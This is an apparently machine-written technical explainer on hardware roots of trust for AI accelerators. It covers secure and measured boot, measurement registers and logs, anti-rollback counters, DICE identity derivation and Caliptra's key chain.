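# Hardware roots of trust and measured boot for AI accelerators, including Caliptra

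## Accelerator firmware and the idea of a root of trust

A hardware root of trust is a small, fixed part of a chip or circuit board that the rest of the machine's security depends on. It checks the first software that runs at power-on, records what ran, and signs the record so that a remote party can judge the machine's state. Servers and PCs have had such parts for years. AI accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that train and run large models) need them too, because they contain several small processors alongside the main one, each running its own software.

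Firmware is code stored in a device's non-volatile memory, so it survives the loss of power. NIST, the US standards agency, noted in 2018 that almost all electronic devices contain some. An accelerator's firmware starts before any model reaches the chip. If someone has altered that firmware, neither the model nor the data that arrives afterwards is safe.

### Switching on one GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, has many parts that carry firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, lists the BIOS, which starts the main processors, and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets an administrator run the server remotely even when no operating system is running. Also on the CPU side, it lists programmable logic chips on two circuit boards, six power supplies, the switches and signal repeaters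 on the PCIe links (the server's internal data connections), Ethernet adapters, solid-state drives and a security chip called a TPM. For the tray that holds the GPUs, it lists a separate management controller, another set of switches and repeaters, and the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs to each other. The guide's 2024 edition, Version 24.08.1, also lists the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 network cards.

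Updating the CPU side from the previous release takes about 85 minutes if the administrator updates one part at a time, and the BMC takes nearly 25 of those minutes. None of this is unique to AI servers. A computer may have tens or hundreds of programmable microcontrollers, according to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the draft of a document that NIST published in final form in 2018 as SP 800-193.

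Each GPU has its own startup sequence. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for the H100's generation. A dedicated security processor starts running as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the CPU. Its first instructions come from boot ROM, memory whose contents are fixed at the factory. The processor finishes its own startup before the operating system loads the driver, the software that operates the GPU. Other microcontrollers on NVIDIA's GPUs take early code from the VBIOS, a series of images in what the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page calls the GPU's ROM. Despite the name, this memory can be rewritten, and administrators can install new VBIOS versions that NVIDIA issues.

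The last pieces of firmware come from the server's disk. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced this step on an H100 by intercepting the launch sequence in NVIDIA's driver. The driver unpacks two firmware images that normally ship with it, copies them into unprotected system memory, and sends the security processor a message with the address of the first image and the material for checking it. The security processor copies that image in, checks it and starts it. The first image then checks and loads the second, which manages the GPU from then on.

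| Code | Where it sits | Who can put new code there |
|---|---|---|
| GPU boot ROM | In the silicon | Nobody, once the chip exists |
| VBIOS | Rewritable memory belonging to the GPU | An administrator of the server, or an intruder with the same rights |
| GPU management firmware | Files that come with the driver | Whoever installs the driver |
| BIOS and BMC firmware | Flash memory in the server | An administrator, on the spot or over the network |
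| Programmable logic | In the logic chip or in flash beside it | An administrator, with a power cycle afterwards |

An administrator can update firmware remotely through a management interface called Redfish, but the device may still refuse to run the new code. Some updates also need more than a restart. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* explains that new code for the logic chips takes effect only after the server's power supplies have completely lost mains power.

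### What altered firmware could do, and who would alter it

Gu and colleagues point out that a GPU's code and data have to be unencrypted in its memory while it works, even if they were encrypted on the way in. That includes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, as well as users' prompts and the model's answers. Firmware that controls this memory could copy or change all of it. This is an inference from the firmware's position, not from a recorded theft of weights, but it fits the harms that Regenscheid lists for firmware in general. Malware in firmware can persist even when the owner reinstalls everything above it. An attacker can use a compromised GPU to attack the rest of the machine, or a compromised network card to send data out or intercept a connection. An attacker may also just want to destroy the hardware.

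Altered settings can be as bad as altered code. CHIPS Alliance (2024) gives the example of debug features that let an operator read raw, unencrypted registers belonging to any customer on the chip. CHIPS Alliance maintains the specification for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. Version 2.0 of the specification dates from July 2025.

On an ordinary GPU server, a host administrator can read and modify the GPU's memory directly over PCIe, without tampering with its firmware, as Gu and colleagues note. The exception is a GPU in confidential-computing mode, which blocks the machine's operator from accessing the data. Firmware checks matter most when that mode is on, since firmware helps to set it up, and when an attacker wants to keep a foothold after losing access to the host.

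Designers of confidential computing treat a malicious administrator as their main adversary. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, this person may control the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), rewrite the VBIOS, gain access through the BMC, move a GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another's, or remove it from its slot. An outside intruder who takes over the host can do nearly all of this, except what requires physical access. The BMC is an obvious route for an attack. Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, wrote in 2022 with his colleague Bryan Kelly that attackers target the BMC's privileged debugging interfaces to get around conventional defences.

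An attacker in the supply chain can target a machine before its owner receives it. CHIPS Alliance warns that an impostor on the production line could get the manufacturer to certify the impostor's key instead of the chip's. Caliptra 1.0 has this gap, and version 2.0 narrows it by protecting the certification request. CHIPS Alliance also considers a thief who obtains a chip's secret before delivery and later impersonates the chip from another location.

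The Caliptra threat model considers attackers' skill and equipment as well as their access. It grades attackers as laypeople, proficient or expert, and their tools range from debuggers to voltage glitching to focused ion beams that cut into the silicon. Voltage glitching disturbs the power supply to make a processor err at a chosen moment. CHIPS Alliance treats attacks that open the chip's package as out of scope. Gu and colleagues do the same in describing NVIDIA's GPUs, and they also exclude denial of service because whoever controls the host can always switch it off.

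### Hashes, signatures, fuses and ROM

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-384, which NVIDIA uses for the firmware image that the driver passes to the GPU, always gives 384 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. In this field, a "measurement" is a hash of code or configuration taken before use.

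The hash identifies a file but doesn't show who made it, so the manufacturer adds a digital signature. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the firmware's hash, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A chip needs only the public key to check firmware, so an attacker who takes the chip apart won't find the key needed to sign a forgery.

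On the H100, the public key arrives in the same message as the signature and the hash. Without a further check, an attacker could sign a forged image with their own private key and send the matching public key. In the remedy Regenscheid describes, the device permanently stores a hash of the genuine public key, hashes whatever key arrives, and checks the signature only if the two hashes match. Storing the hash instead of the key also saves space, since a 3,072-bit RSA key, the size in NVIDIA's message, takes up at least 384 bytes, while its SHA-384 hash takes up 48.

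A valid signature does not guarantee that firmware is safe. Anyone who steals the private key can sign malware. A signature on an old version also remains valid after a researcher finds a vulnerability in that version, so a device must compare version numbers as well to reject the old one.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The signer may have a certificate signed by someone else, and so on, forming a certificate chain that ends in a root certificate, which its owner signed with its own key. No higher authority confirms the root certificate, so anyone checking the chain must already have a genuine copy of the root. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the H100's chain. The GPU supplies two, one for its permanent identity and one for the key it uses to sign reports, and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised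 driver could supply a false root certificate, so the checking software discards the driver's copy and uses its own.

Trust in firmware has to start from something an attacker cannot rewrite. A chip's first instructions come from its boot ROM, which is built into the silicon and is the same in every chip of a given design. Fuses hold the values that can differ between chips. The manufacturer, or sometimes the owner, can burn a fuse once, and nobody can restore it. This makes fuses suitable for storing a per-chip secret, the hash of a public key, or a counter that rules out old firmware versions.

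Making ROM tamper-proof also prevents manufacturers from patching it, a trade-off that Regenscheid asks them to weigh carefully. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in three open-source root-of-trust projects. They observe that a mistake in boot ROM stays in every device the manufacturer has shipped.

### The jobs of a root of trust

One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." Regenscheid explains that the trust is implicit because the device's security functions depend on the root behaving as expected, and "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Every other check on the device depends on the root, so a corrupt root could pass anything, including itself. Calling a component a root of trust therefore means that the device relies on it and doesn't imply that it is well made. According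 to Regenscheid, the vendor that provides the root is responsible for making it trustworthy.

Each stage of firmware extends the chain of trust from the root by either blocking the next stage if its signature is invalid (secure boot) or recording its hash (measured boot). SP 800-193 calls for protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from them. The Caliptra specification assigns these functions to roots of trust for update, detection and recovery, respectively, and adds roots of trust for measurement and identity.

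Measurement means hashing code and configuration before use and keeping the results where later code cannot change them. Identity means holding a key that no other chip has, so a signed measurement identifies one device and its manufacturer. Without such a key, an attacker could answer a challenge with measurements from another, healthy machine.

The root of trust for update checks new firmware before the device accepts it. Regenscheid separates authenticity from authorisation. Firmware is authentic if it comes from the manufacturer and arrives intact, but the machine's owner may still not want it. Caliptra addresses this by having both the manufacturer and the owner sign its firmware.

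Detection catches corruption that got past the update check, and recovery restores a good copy. But Regenscheid warns that if an administrator's policy restores the same version that the attacker exploited, the result may be a cycle of attack and recovery.

One component does not have to do all five jobs. Caliptra's core takes measurements and provides an identity for the whole chip, but it detects corruption only in its own firmware. The rest of the chip can use those measurements to build its own detection. An additional Caliptra subsystem or another root of trust on the board handles update and recovery. CHIPS Alliance argues that this division does not weaken security, because an attacker with physical access can trivially defeat update and recovery wherever the designer puts them. Against such an attacker, the designers give up on keeping the machine working and aim instead to make the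 tampering evident.

### Inside the chip or beside it

A root of trust can be a separate chip on the board or a block inside the processor, which engineers call a system on chip (SoC) when it combines many functions on one piece of silicon. The DGX H100 has separate chips, and its firmware list includes an external root of trust for the BMC, another for the BIOS and one on the GPU tray. As MacDonald and colleagues describe, a separate chip can verify a neighbouring component's firmware before letting it start, so it can protect components that have no root of trust of their own.

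A root of trust on a separate chip is vulnerable through its wiring. The chip commonly reads firmware from flash memory over a simple serial connection called SPI, and an attacker can insert a small circuit, called an interposer, into that connection. The interposer can present the genuine firmware when the root of trust checks it and different firmware when the processor loads it. CHIPS Alliance says a physical attacker with "reasonable skill" can do this, and gives it as the reason for placing measurement and identity inside the SoC, where the same attacker faces a much higher barrier. TPMs have had a similar problem. According to Russinovich and Kelly, attackers with physical access can tap the connection between the TPM and CPU to falsify measurements or steal secrets. Their solution was a firmware update that authenticates and encrypts the traffic, so a separate chip can be made more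 secure.

Attackers can also reach an internal root of trust, because glitching and power analysis work without opening the package. The Caliptra threat model includes both attacks, but its countermeasures are strong recommendations, and the company that builds the SoC is responsible for physical protection. An H100 can have both an internal and an external root of trust. Gu and colleagues, citing a post by an NVIDIA engineer, report that on boards with the external root, a Microchip CEC1736 controller, that chip and the GPU's boot ROM each authenticate the security processor's firmware.

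### Who judges the record

A signed record of what ran on a device is useful only if someone compares it with what should have run. In remote attestation, the device sends its signed measurements, called evidence, to a remote party for that comparison. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard names for the parties. The device is the attester. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements that a healthy device should show, and reports a result. The relying party acts on that result.

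In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer wants to run its machine-learning model on devices that customers own, without letting the customers see the model's details. The manufacturer's service releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only if the device passes attestation. That service is the relying party, and the customer may be the attacker. One organisation can fill more than one role, for instance by running both the verifier and the service that holds the keys.

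Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", a qualification that matters in practice. They distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the device, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. A verifier may correctly report that a GPU is running genuine firmware two releases old, but the relying party must still decide whether to send that GPU the weights of an unreleased model.

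## Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, each stage of a device's startup checks a signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the check fails. In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next stage and then runs it regardless of the hash. A chip can implement either one without the other. Secure boot doesn't require the chip to keep a record of what it ran. Because measured boot doesn't block any code, a chip that uses it alone may run malware while accurately recording the malware's hash.

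*A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, 1997) gave an early definition of secure boot for ordinary PCs, in which the machine runs only code that is explicitly trusted or has passed an integrity check. The system it described, AEGIS, could also repair a component that failed its check. Without repair, an attacker can disable a machine by corrupting a single component.

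Measured boot is more permissive than secure boot. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) is the standard for TPMs, security chips that store measurements and sign reports of them. It allows a machine to enter any state, including an insecure one, provided that the machine reports the state accurately. Someone else then decides how to respond. The group, an industry standards body, has since revised the standard, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists Version 185, from March 2026, as the latest.

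People don't always use these names consistently. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux*, a 2020 article on opensource.com, uses "trusted boot" for a process that measures each component and immediately compares the result with a known good value. It adds that people sometimes misleadingly call measured boot and trusted boot "secure boot".

### One boot chain under each scheme

A chip might start in three stages. The boot ROM runs first and loads the first mutable code (FMC), the earliest firmware that anyone can change after manufacture. The FMC then loads the runtime firmware, which controls the chip while it operates.

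Under secure boot, the ROM copies the FMC into the chip's memory, along with its signature and the manufacturer's public key. It checks the key against the hash in the fuses and the signature against the key, and starts the FMC only if both checks pass. The FMC then checks the runtime firmware in the same way, and boot stops if any check fails.

In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, the manufacturer signs only a short header. The header contains a hash of a table of contents, which contains a hash of each firmware image. The signatures on the header therefore cover both the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware, which reduces the number of slow signature checks during startup.

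Secure boot gives a remote customer no evidence of what the chip is running. The chip could send a message saying that every check passed, but a chip running an attacker's firmware could send the same message. Even a customer who is sure that the checks took place doesn't know which of the manufacturer's many signed releases is running.

Under measured boot, the ROM hashes the first mutable code (FMC), records the hash in a protected register and starts the FMC without checking whether it is authorized. The FMC does the same with the runtime firmware. When a party requests the measurements, the root of trust signs the register's contents and sends them.

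The ROM records the FMC's hash before running it, so if an attacker has replaced the FMC, the replacement's hash is recorded before any of the attacker's code runs. The malicious FMC can then record a false hash for the runtime firmware, but it can't remove its own hash from the record. A verifier therefore has to read the record from the beginning, and should trust the FMC's entry for the runtime firmware only after recognising the FMC's own hash.

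The Trusted Computing Group describes secure boot and measured boot as two ways of passing trust along a chain, which differ in who decides what code is acceptable. The manufacturer decides if its code runs only the next stage it expects, even when another company wrote that stage. If the manufacturer's code runs the next stage regardless, the verifier has to decide, and needs to know which hashes belong to good code or which belong to bad code. The group thinks manufacturers often can't keep that role for long, because modern machines run code from too many suppliers.

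A chip can also do both. In the Caliptra design, as CHIPS Alliance describes it, each stage fetches the next one, authenticates it, measures it and then executes it. A designer could swap the order of authentication and measurement, as long as both come before execution and apply to the copy that will run. Otherwise an attacker could change the code after the check, so Regenscheid's guidelines require devices to protect critical firmware from modification by software after copying it into working memory.

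With both schemes in place, the chip blocks firmware that the manufacturer never signed, and the verifier can see which signed release is running.

Measured boot can also have consequences on the machine itself, although it never stops code from running. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a TPM that lets software use a private key only when the measurement registers hold particular values. Altered firmware would still start on such a machine, but it couldn't use the key.

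### The extend rule and the log

A boot process may produce dozens of measurements, and a chip has little protected memory to keep them in. It could simply store the latest one, but then malicious code could overwrite the evidence against itself. Measurement registers avoid both problems. Software can't write a value into one directly. It can only submit a measurement, and the hardware then "extends" the register by the following rule:

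**new = H(old || measurement)**

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the inputs are joined end to end. With SHA-384, the old value and the measurement are 48 bytes each, and the hash of those 96 bytes is also 48 bytes. The register therefore stays the same size however many measurements go into it. The TPM standard calls this register a platform configuration register, or PCR.

Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that a register's value represents a unique sequence of extensions because designers assume that the hash function is one-to-one. No hash function is, since there are more possible inputs than outputs, but the assumption holds in practice if nobody can find two inputs that share a result. Whether anyone can depends on the function. The older TPM 1.2 chips that Osborn and Challener describe use SHA-1, with 20-byte registers, and CHIPS Alliance now treats SHA-1 as providing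 no security in its threat model.

A verifier who knows the expected register value for a whole sequence of measurements can compare it directly with the reported value, but often there are too many legitimate sequences for that. The machine therefore also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. To check the log, the verifier starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn, and compares the result with the value that the root of trust signed. If they match, the verifier can decide whether each entry is acceptable.

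A toy version shows how this works. Replace the hash function with simple arithmetic:

**new = (3 × old + measurement) mod 101**

Here "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The register starts at 0. The ROM measures the FMC as 17, so the register becomes 3 × 0 + 17 = 17. The FMC then measures the runtime firmware as 40, so the register becomes 3 × 17 + 40 = 91. The chip signs the value 91.

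| Log the verifier receives | Replay gives | Matches 91? |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 40 (the true log) | 91 | Yes |
| 40, 17 (order swapped) | 36 | No |
| 40 (first entry left out) | 40 | No |
| 17 (last entry left out) | 17 | No |
| 17, 40, 5 (an entry added) | 76 | No |

The order matters because the rule multiplies the old value by 3. If the rule only added the numbers, 17 then 40 would give the same total as 40 then 17.

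The toy hash is not secure, because an attacker can use subtraction to find a measurement that produces the desired value. Suppose an attacker installs a malicious FMC whose measurement is 60. The register now holds 60, and tripling it gives 180, which leaves a remainder of 79. The attacker wants 91, so the malicious code submits a measurement of 12. Since 79 + 12 = 91, the register now matches the log of an untampered boot. With SHA-384, the attacker would also have to find a measurement that turns the current value into the desired one, but subtraction would not work, and guessing would take around 2³⁸⁴ attempts.

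The log needs no protection, because any change to it makes the replay fail. It can sit on an ordinary disk under the attacker's control. CHIPS Alliance calls such a log "tamper evident by design". An attacker can still delete the log, and the verifier may then be unable to interpret the number it has left, which is a good reason to reject the machine.

Replay can detect that someone removed a log entry after its measurement went into the register, but it can't detect that a measurement was never taken. If a bug let the ROM start the FMC without measuring it, the register and the log would still match. Before Caliptra's own firmware loads, its ROM can store at most eight measurements from the rest of the chip. If the chip needs to record more, the Caliptra specification requires it to disable attestation until the next full restart, so that it never signs a record with missing measurements.

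### Four test cases

| What is on the chip | Secure boot alone | Measured boot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned firmware | Blocks it | Runs it and records an unfamiliar hash |
| Correctly signed firmware with a known flaw | Runs it | Runs it and records a hash that an up-to-date verifier will reject |
| An older signed version, put back by an attacker | Runs it, unless a version counter rules it out | Runs it and records the old version's hash |
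| Correct firmware with debug mode enabled | Runs it | Runs it, and the record looks normal unless it includes settings |

Secure boot works best against unsigned firmware, because it stops the attacker's code from running even if no verifier checks the machine. Measured boot records the firmware but lets it run, so the code may do damage before a verifier checks the record. If no verifier ever checks it, measured boot achieves nothing. Measured boot works well when the machine must pass a check before receiving anything valuable, such as a model's weights, because the malicious firmware has nothing to steal yet.

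Measured boot handles flawed but signed firmware better than secure boot does. Secure boot continues to accept the firmware after a researcher publishes the flaw, whereas a verifier can reject it the same day by removing one hash from its list of acceptable values, with no change to the chips. The Trusted Computing Group recommends recording the signer's identity as well as the hash where individual pieces of code may need to be revoked. The verifier can then check an unfamiliar hash with the vendor that signed the code. With only the hash, it would need a central database of all revoked code.

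A manufacturer could instead revoke the signing key. Caliptra has fuses for this, and CHIPS Alliance allows up to four elliptic-curve manufacturer keys. But revoking a key also invalidates every good release signed with it, so revocation is a better response to a stolen key than to a bug.

### Version counters

In a rollback attack, an attacker who can't forge a signature installs an old, validly signed release with a known vulnerability. Regenscheid's guidelines require that a device's update mechanism be able to prevent unauthorised returns to an earlier, authentic version with a security weakness. Because the requirement covers only unauthorised returns, it still allows an administrator to go back for a good reason.

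The usual defence against firmware rollback is a security version number (SVN) in the signed part of the firmware, together with a counter in the chip's fuses. The boot code refuses any firmware whose SVN is lower than the counter, even if its signature is valid. An attacker can't edit the SVN on an old release without invalidating the signature, and can't lower the counter because burning a fuse is irreversible.

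The SVN is separate from the ordinary release number, and CHIPS Alliance's firmware format has a field for each. This lets a manufacturer issue many releases with the same SVN and raise it only when it wants to retire everything older. Suppose releases 7.0 and 7.1 have SVN 4, and release 7.2 fixes a serious flaw and has SVN 5. While the counter in the fuses stands at 4, all three releases will boot, so installing 7.2 doesn't by itself keep out an attacker who has a copy of 7.1. The device rejects the older releases only after someone burns the counter up to 5. From then on, the operator can't return to 7.1 either, even if 7.2 crashes under load.

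An operator with thousands of machines would therefore want to test 7.2 widely before burning any fuses, which would leave its machines open to rollback during the test. According to CHIPS Alliance, it is critical for the largest cloud companies to be able to enforce strong anti-rollback and still return to a previous version. Each chip also has a limited number of fuses. Under the Caliptra specification, each counter must reach at least 64, and manufacturers are expected to use it sparingly.

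Designs differ over who controls the counter. In OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that Google uses in Chromebooks, the owner's software can ask the first mutable boot stage to change the minimum acceptable version, as MacDonald and colleagues describe. Caliptra has a fuse that turns off its version check, for vendors that prefer to handle rollback with a separate root of trust on the board.

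Caliptra also uses the SVN to limit what older firmware can read. Its ROM derives a chain of secret keys, one for each SVN, using a one-way function that turns each key into the key for the next lower SVN. Firmware with SVN 5 can therefore calculate the keys for SVN 4 and below, but firmware with SVN 4 can't calculate the key for SVN 5. Even if an attacker starts the old release, that firmware can't decrypt data encrypted under the newer key.

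Measured boot can detect a rollback without a counter because the old release has a different hash. But this works only if the verifier has removed the old hash from its list of accepted hashes.

### Why settings need measuring too

Both schemes can miss the last case in the table, a chip in debug mode. Engineers use this mode to find faults, and it may let them stop the processor, read its memory and change what it does next. The chip can be running exactly the firmware that the manufacturer signed, so the signature is valid and the hash matches the one the verifier expects, even while someone with a debugging cable reads a customer's data out of the registers.

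The remedy is to measure settings too. The Trusted Computing Group's definition of a measurement allows this because it covers anything that may change how far a machine deserves trust, including a plain data value or an indication of who signed some code. Caliptra's ROM extends its registers with a list of settings before it adds the hash of the FMC. The list includes whether debug access is locked, whether the chip is in manufacturing or production, the firmware's SVN and the fuse counter's value.

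The measurement also includes the fuse that turns off the version check. If that fuse is burned, the ROM records the counter as 0. A verifier can therefore distinguish a chip that would accept a vulnerable old release at its next restart from one that runs the same firmware but would reject that release. The ROM separately measures the manufacturer's and owner's public keys, which shows whose signatures the chip accepts.

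A setting can change after the chip has recorded it. For example, an engineer might unlock debug mode an hour after startup, when the register already lists it as locked. When someone unlocks debugging, Caliptra erases its secrets before opening the debug port, so it no longer has the keys to sign the outdated record. Locking the chip again requires a full restart, which produces a new record. For the same reason, CHIPS Alliance requires a root of trust to control the settings it reports. If another part of the chip could change them freely, the root of trust couldn't guarantee that its reports were accurate.

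Measuring settings makes the verifier's job harder. Ten on/off settings can produce 1,024 different final register values for a single firmware release, and keeping a list of these values for every release is impractical. With the log, the verifier can instead replay the measurements once and then judge ten separate entries.

### Who measures the first measurer?

The hash of the runtime firmware is only as reliable as the FMC that calculated it, and the hash of the FMC is only as reliable as the ROM. No earlier code measures the ROM, and adding a stage to do so would leave that new stage unmeasured. Secure boot has the same problem, since no earlier code verifies the code that performs the first signature check.

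The Trusted Computing Group calls the code at the start of the chain the core root of trust for measurement. This code first sends the TPM a set of values that identify the code. A verifier can use these values to tell one version from another, but they don't prove that the code behaves well, because a malicious replacement could send the genuine version's values.

Because the ROM is immutable, a verifier doesn't have to ask whether an attacker has altered it since the chip left the factory. The ROM also runs just after power-on, when the machine is in a known state. As the Trusted Computing Group points out, the starting code has exclusive control at that point, so no other software can interfere with its first measurements.

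Some processors can start a new chain of measurements after boot, without a restart. The processor measures a region of memory, protects it and starts running the code there. The standard calls this a dynamic root of trust for measurement, and it can return a machine from an unknown state to a known one. But the verifier still has to trust something to take the first measurement correctly, and here that is the processor's hardware.

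No measurement on the chip can establish whether the ROM was correct to begin with. That evidence has to come from the manufacturer's reputation, certificates that describe how it built the part, and evaluation by outside experts. Caliptra's source code is also public, so anyone can inspect it for mistakes, but inspecting it doesn't prove that a factory built a particular chip from that code.

Because the ROM is immutable, a manufacturer can't patch a bug in it. A mistake in the signature check could let an attacker run any firmware on every chip of that design, and a mistake in the measuring code could let them falsify the record. A firmware update can't repair either mistake, because the ROM finishes checking and measuring before the updated firmware starts.

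Designers can reduce the risk by giving the ROM less to do, but even a minimal root of trust needs a fair amount of permanent code. In version 2.0.2 of CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, the ROM handles three types of signature, derives the chip's identity keys, controls debug unlocking and responds to sixteen kinds of command before any firmware has loaded. The ROM also tests its cryptographic functions against known answers before using them, which can catch a faulty circuit but not a command that the designers forgot to restrict.

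## Device identity derived from firmware (DICE)

A private key built into a chip lets a verifier confirm which chip signed its challenge, but not which firmware the chip is running, because the key stays the same whatever firmware is loaded.

Signing the measurements as well helps only if altered firmware can't use the key freely. Otherwise, malware can sign the hashes of the genuine firmware. A TPM prevents this by keeping the key and the measurement registers in separate hardware, but many of the small processors in a server have no TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes a method called DICE for such devices. It makes the key depend on the firmware, so a chip with altered firmware gets a different key and can't produce the old one.

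### Deriving a secret, a key and a certificate

DICE starts from a Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random value that differs from chip to chip. At each reset the boot ROM, where DICE usually sits, goes through four steps:

1. It hashes the first stage of firmware. It can also include the chip's security state, such as whether debug mode is on.
2. It combines this hash with the UDS to calculate a new secret, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI).
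3. It locks the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and hands it the CDI.

For the second step, the Trusted Computing Group allows a plain hash but notes that HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key, protects the UDS better:

**CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))**

Anyone who has the UDS and the firmware's hash can compute the CDI, but recovering the UDS from the CDI and the hash is impractical. The firmware therefore receives a secret that depends on the UDS without having access to the UDS itself.

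A chip with several boot stages can repeat the calculation at each handover. In Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed recipe for implementing the standard, each stage uses its own CDI where the ROM used the UDS:

**next CDI = HMAC(current CDI, H(next stage || security state))**

Google's default function is built from HMAC, and its profile hashes five inputs together: the code, its configuration, the keys that secure boot accepts, a one-byte mode (such as normal or debug), and an optional hidden value that appears in no certificate.

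A CDI has to stay secret, so a chip can't send it to a verifier as proof. Instead, the current stage uses the next stage's CDI to seed a key pair. It then uses its own private key to sign a certificate containing the next stage's public key and measurements. Before the next stage starts, the current one destroys or locks its own CDI.

The last stage signs the verifier's challenge. The verifier then follows the certificates back to a key the manufacturer has certified and reads the hash of every stage on the way.

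DICE derives the key for each stage at boot, so the chip doesn't need to store these keys. If the chip instead made a random key for each stage and kept it in flash memory, altered firmware might read the old key. An unchanged chip derives the same keys at every boot, so an owner can certify one of them once and keep relying on it.

DICE measures firmware only when it starts. The Trusted Computing Group warns that an attacker who exploits a bug in genuine firmware that is already running and copies its CDI may be able to impersonate the device. Patching the firmware changes its hash and therefore its CDI, and the attacker can't calculate the new CDI from the stolen one. But if the attacker has an earlier stage's CDI, patching only the later stage doesn't help, because they can calculate its new CDI from the stolen one and the patched firmware's hash.

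A firmware update changes the CDI, so if firmware encrypts a disk with a key derived from its CDI, the disk becomes unreadable after the next update. Google therefore defines a second CDI for encryption, which leaves out the code and configuration and so stays the same after an update.

### Two chips and one altered byte

In this example, chips A and B are the same model. In each, the ROM starts the first mutable code (FMC), which starts the runtime firmware. B's FMC differs from A's by one byte. The example also assumes that A and B share one UDS, because real chips must have unrelated UDS values, which would make every key different from the start.

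| | Chip A compared with chip B |
|---|---|
| Key from the UDS, and the manufacturer's certificate for it | Same |
| Hash of the FMC | Different |
| FMC's CDI and key pair | Different |
| FMC's certificate | Same signing key, but different hash and public key inside |
| Hash of the runtime firmware | Same |
| Runtime firmware's CDI and key pair | Different, because the FMC's CDI went into the calculation |
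| Runtime firmware's certificate | Same hash inside, but different signing key and public key |

Both chains are valid, so a verifier that checked only the signatures would accept B. It must also compare the FMC's hash with the expected value to detect the altered byte.

The altered FMC could send A's certificates, which aren't secret, to pass for the genuine one, but it would also have to sign the verifier's challenge with A's private key. Calculating that key requires A's CDI, and calculating the CDI requires the UDS, which the ROM locked before the altered code began to run. As with measurement registers, the altered FMC can still report a false hash for the runtime firmware.

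If the altered byte had been in the runtime firmware, the FMC's key and certificate would have been the same on both chips, and the two chains would have diverged one step later.

In practice, a verifier compares hashes rather than keys. Ten thousand healthy GPUs running the same FMC each have a different FMC key, but the certificates for those keys all contain the same FMC hash.

DICE doesn't measure its own code. The Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to make that code updatable, and an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, so customers have to trust the manufacturer's update process. Caliptra avoids this by running DICE from its ROM and hardware.

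### Caliptra's chain from the UDS to the leaf

Caliptra's chain has two identities that don't depend on firmware, two that do, and a leaf key that signs for the rest of the chip.

| Identity | What goes into its secret | Who signs its certificate | Measurements in the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID (initial device identity) | The UDS | The vendor | None |
| LDevID (local device identity) | IDevID's CDI and the owner's field entropy | The ROM, with the IDevID key | None |
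| AliasFMC | LDevID's CDI, the chip's settings, the firmware signers' keys and the FMC's hash | The ROM, with the LDevID key | Settings, version numbers, signers' keys and the FMC's hash |
| AliasRT | AliasFMC's CDI and the runtime firmware's hash | The FMC, with the AliasFMC key | Runtime firmware's hash and version number |
| Leaf | AliasRT's CDI and measurements of other firmware on the chip | The runtime firmware, with the AliasRT key | Measurements from the rest of the chip |

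The fuses hold an encrypted 512-bit seed for the Unique Device Secret (UDS), and only Caliptra's hardware has the key to decrypt it. On a full restart, the hardware decrypts the seed, puts the UDS in a protected key store that software can't read, and clears the fuse registers and the decryption key.

**IDevID.** According to CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, the ROM uses the UDS as an HMAC key and the fixed text "idevid_cdi" as the message. The result is the first CDI. The ROM then erases the UDS and derives the IDevID key pair. Firmware plays no part in this, so the IDevID key stays the same for the life of the chip. (Version 2.0 derives two key pairs for every identity, one of them for a post-quantum signature algorithm.)

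**LDevID.** The ROM derives a new CDI from the old one and field entropy, random bits that the chip's owner can burn into its fuses after delivery. The new CDI overwrites the old one in the key store. After signing the LDevID certificate, the ROM erases the IDevID private key so that firmware that loads later can't use it.

**AliasFMC** is the first identity that depends on firmware. The ROM extends the measurement register with the settings, the signers' keys and the FMC's hash, then calculates AliasFMC's CDI from the register's value and LDevID's CDI. The certificate contains one hash of the settings and signers' keys and another of the FMC. It also gives the version numbers of the firmware and the fuse counter in readable form, and has a flag that the ROM sets if debugging is unlocked.

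The FMC mixes its CDI with the runtime firmware's hash to derive a new CDI and the AliasRT key, then signs a certificate for that key. It passes the new CDI and key to the runtime firmware but withholds its own CDI and key.

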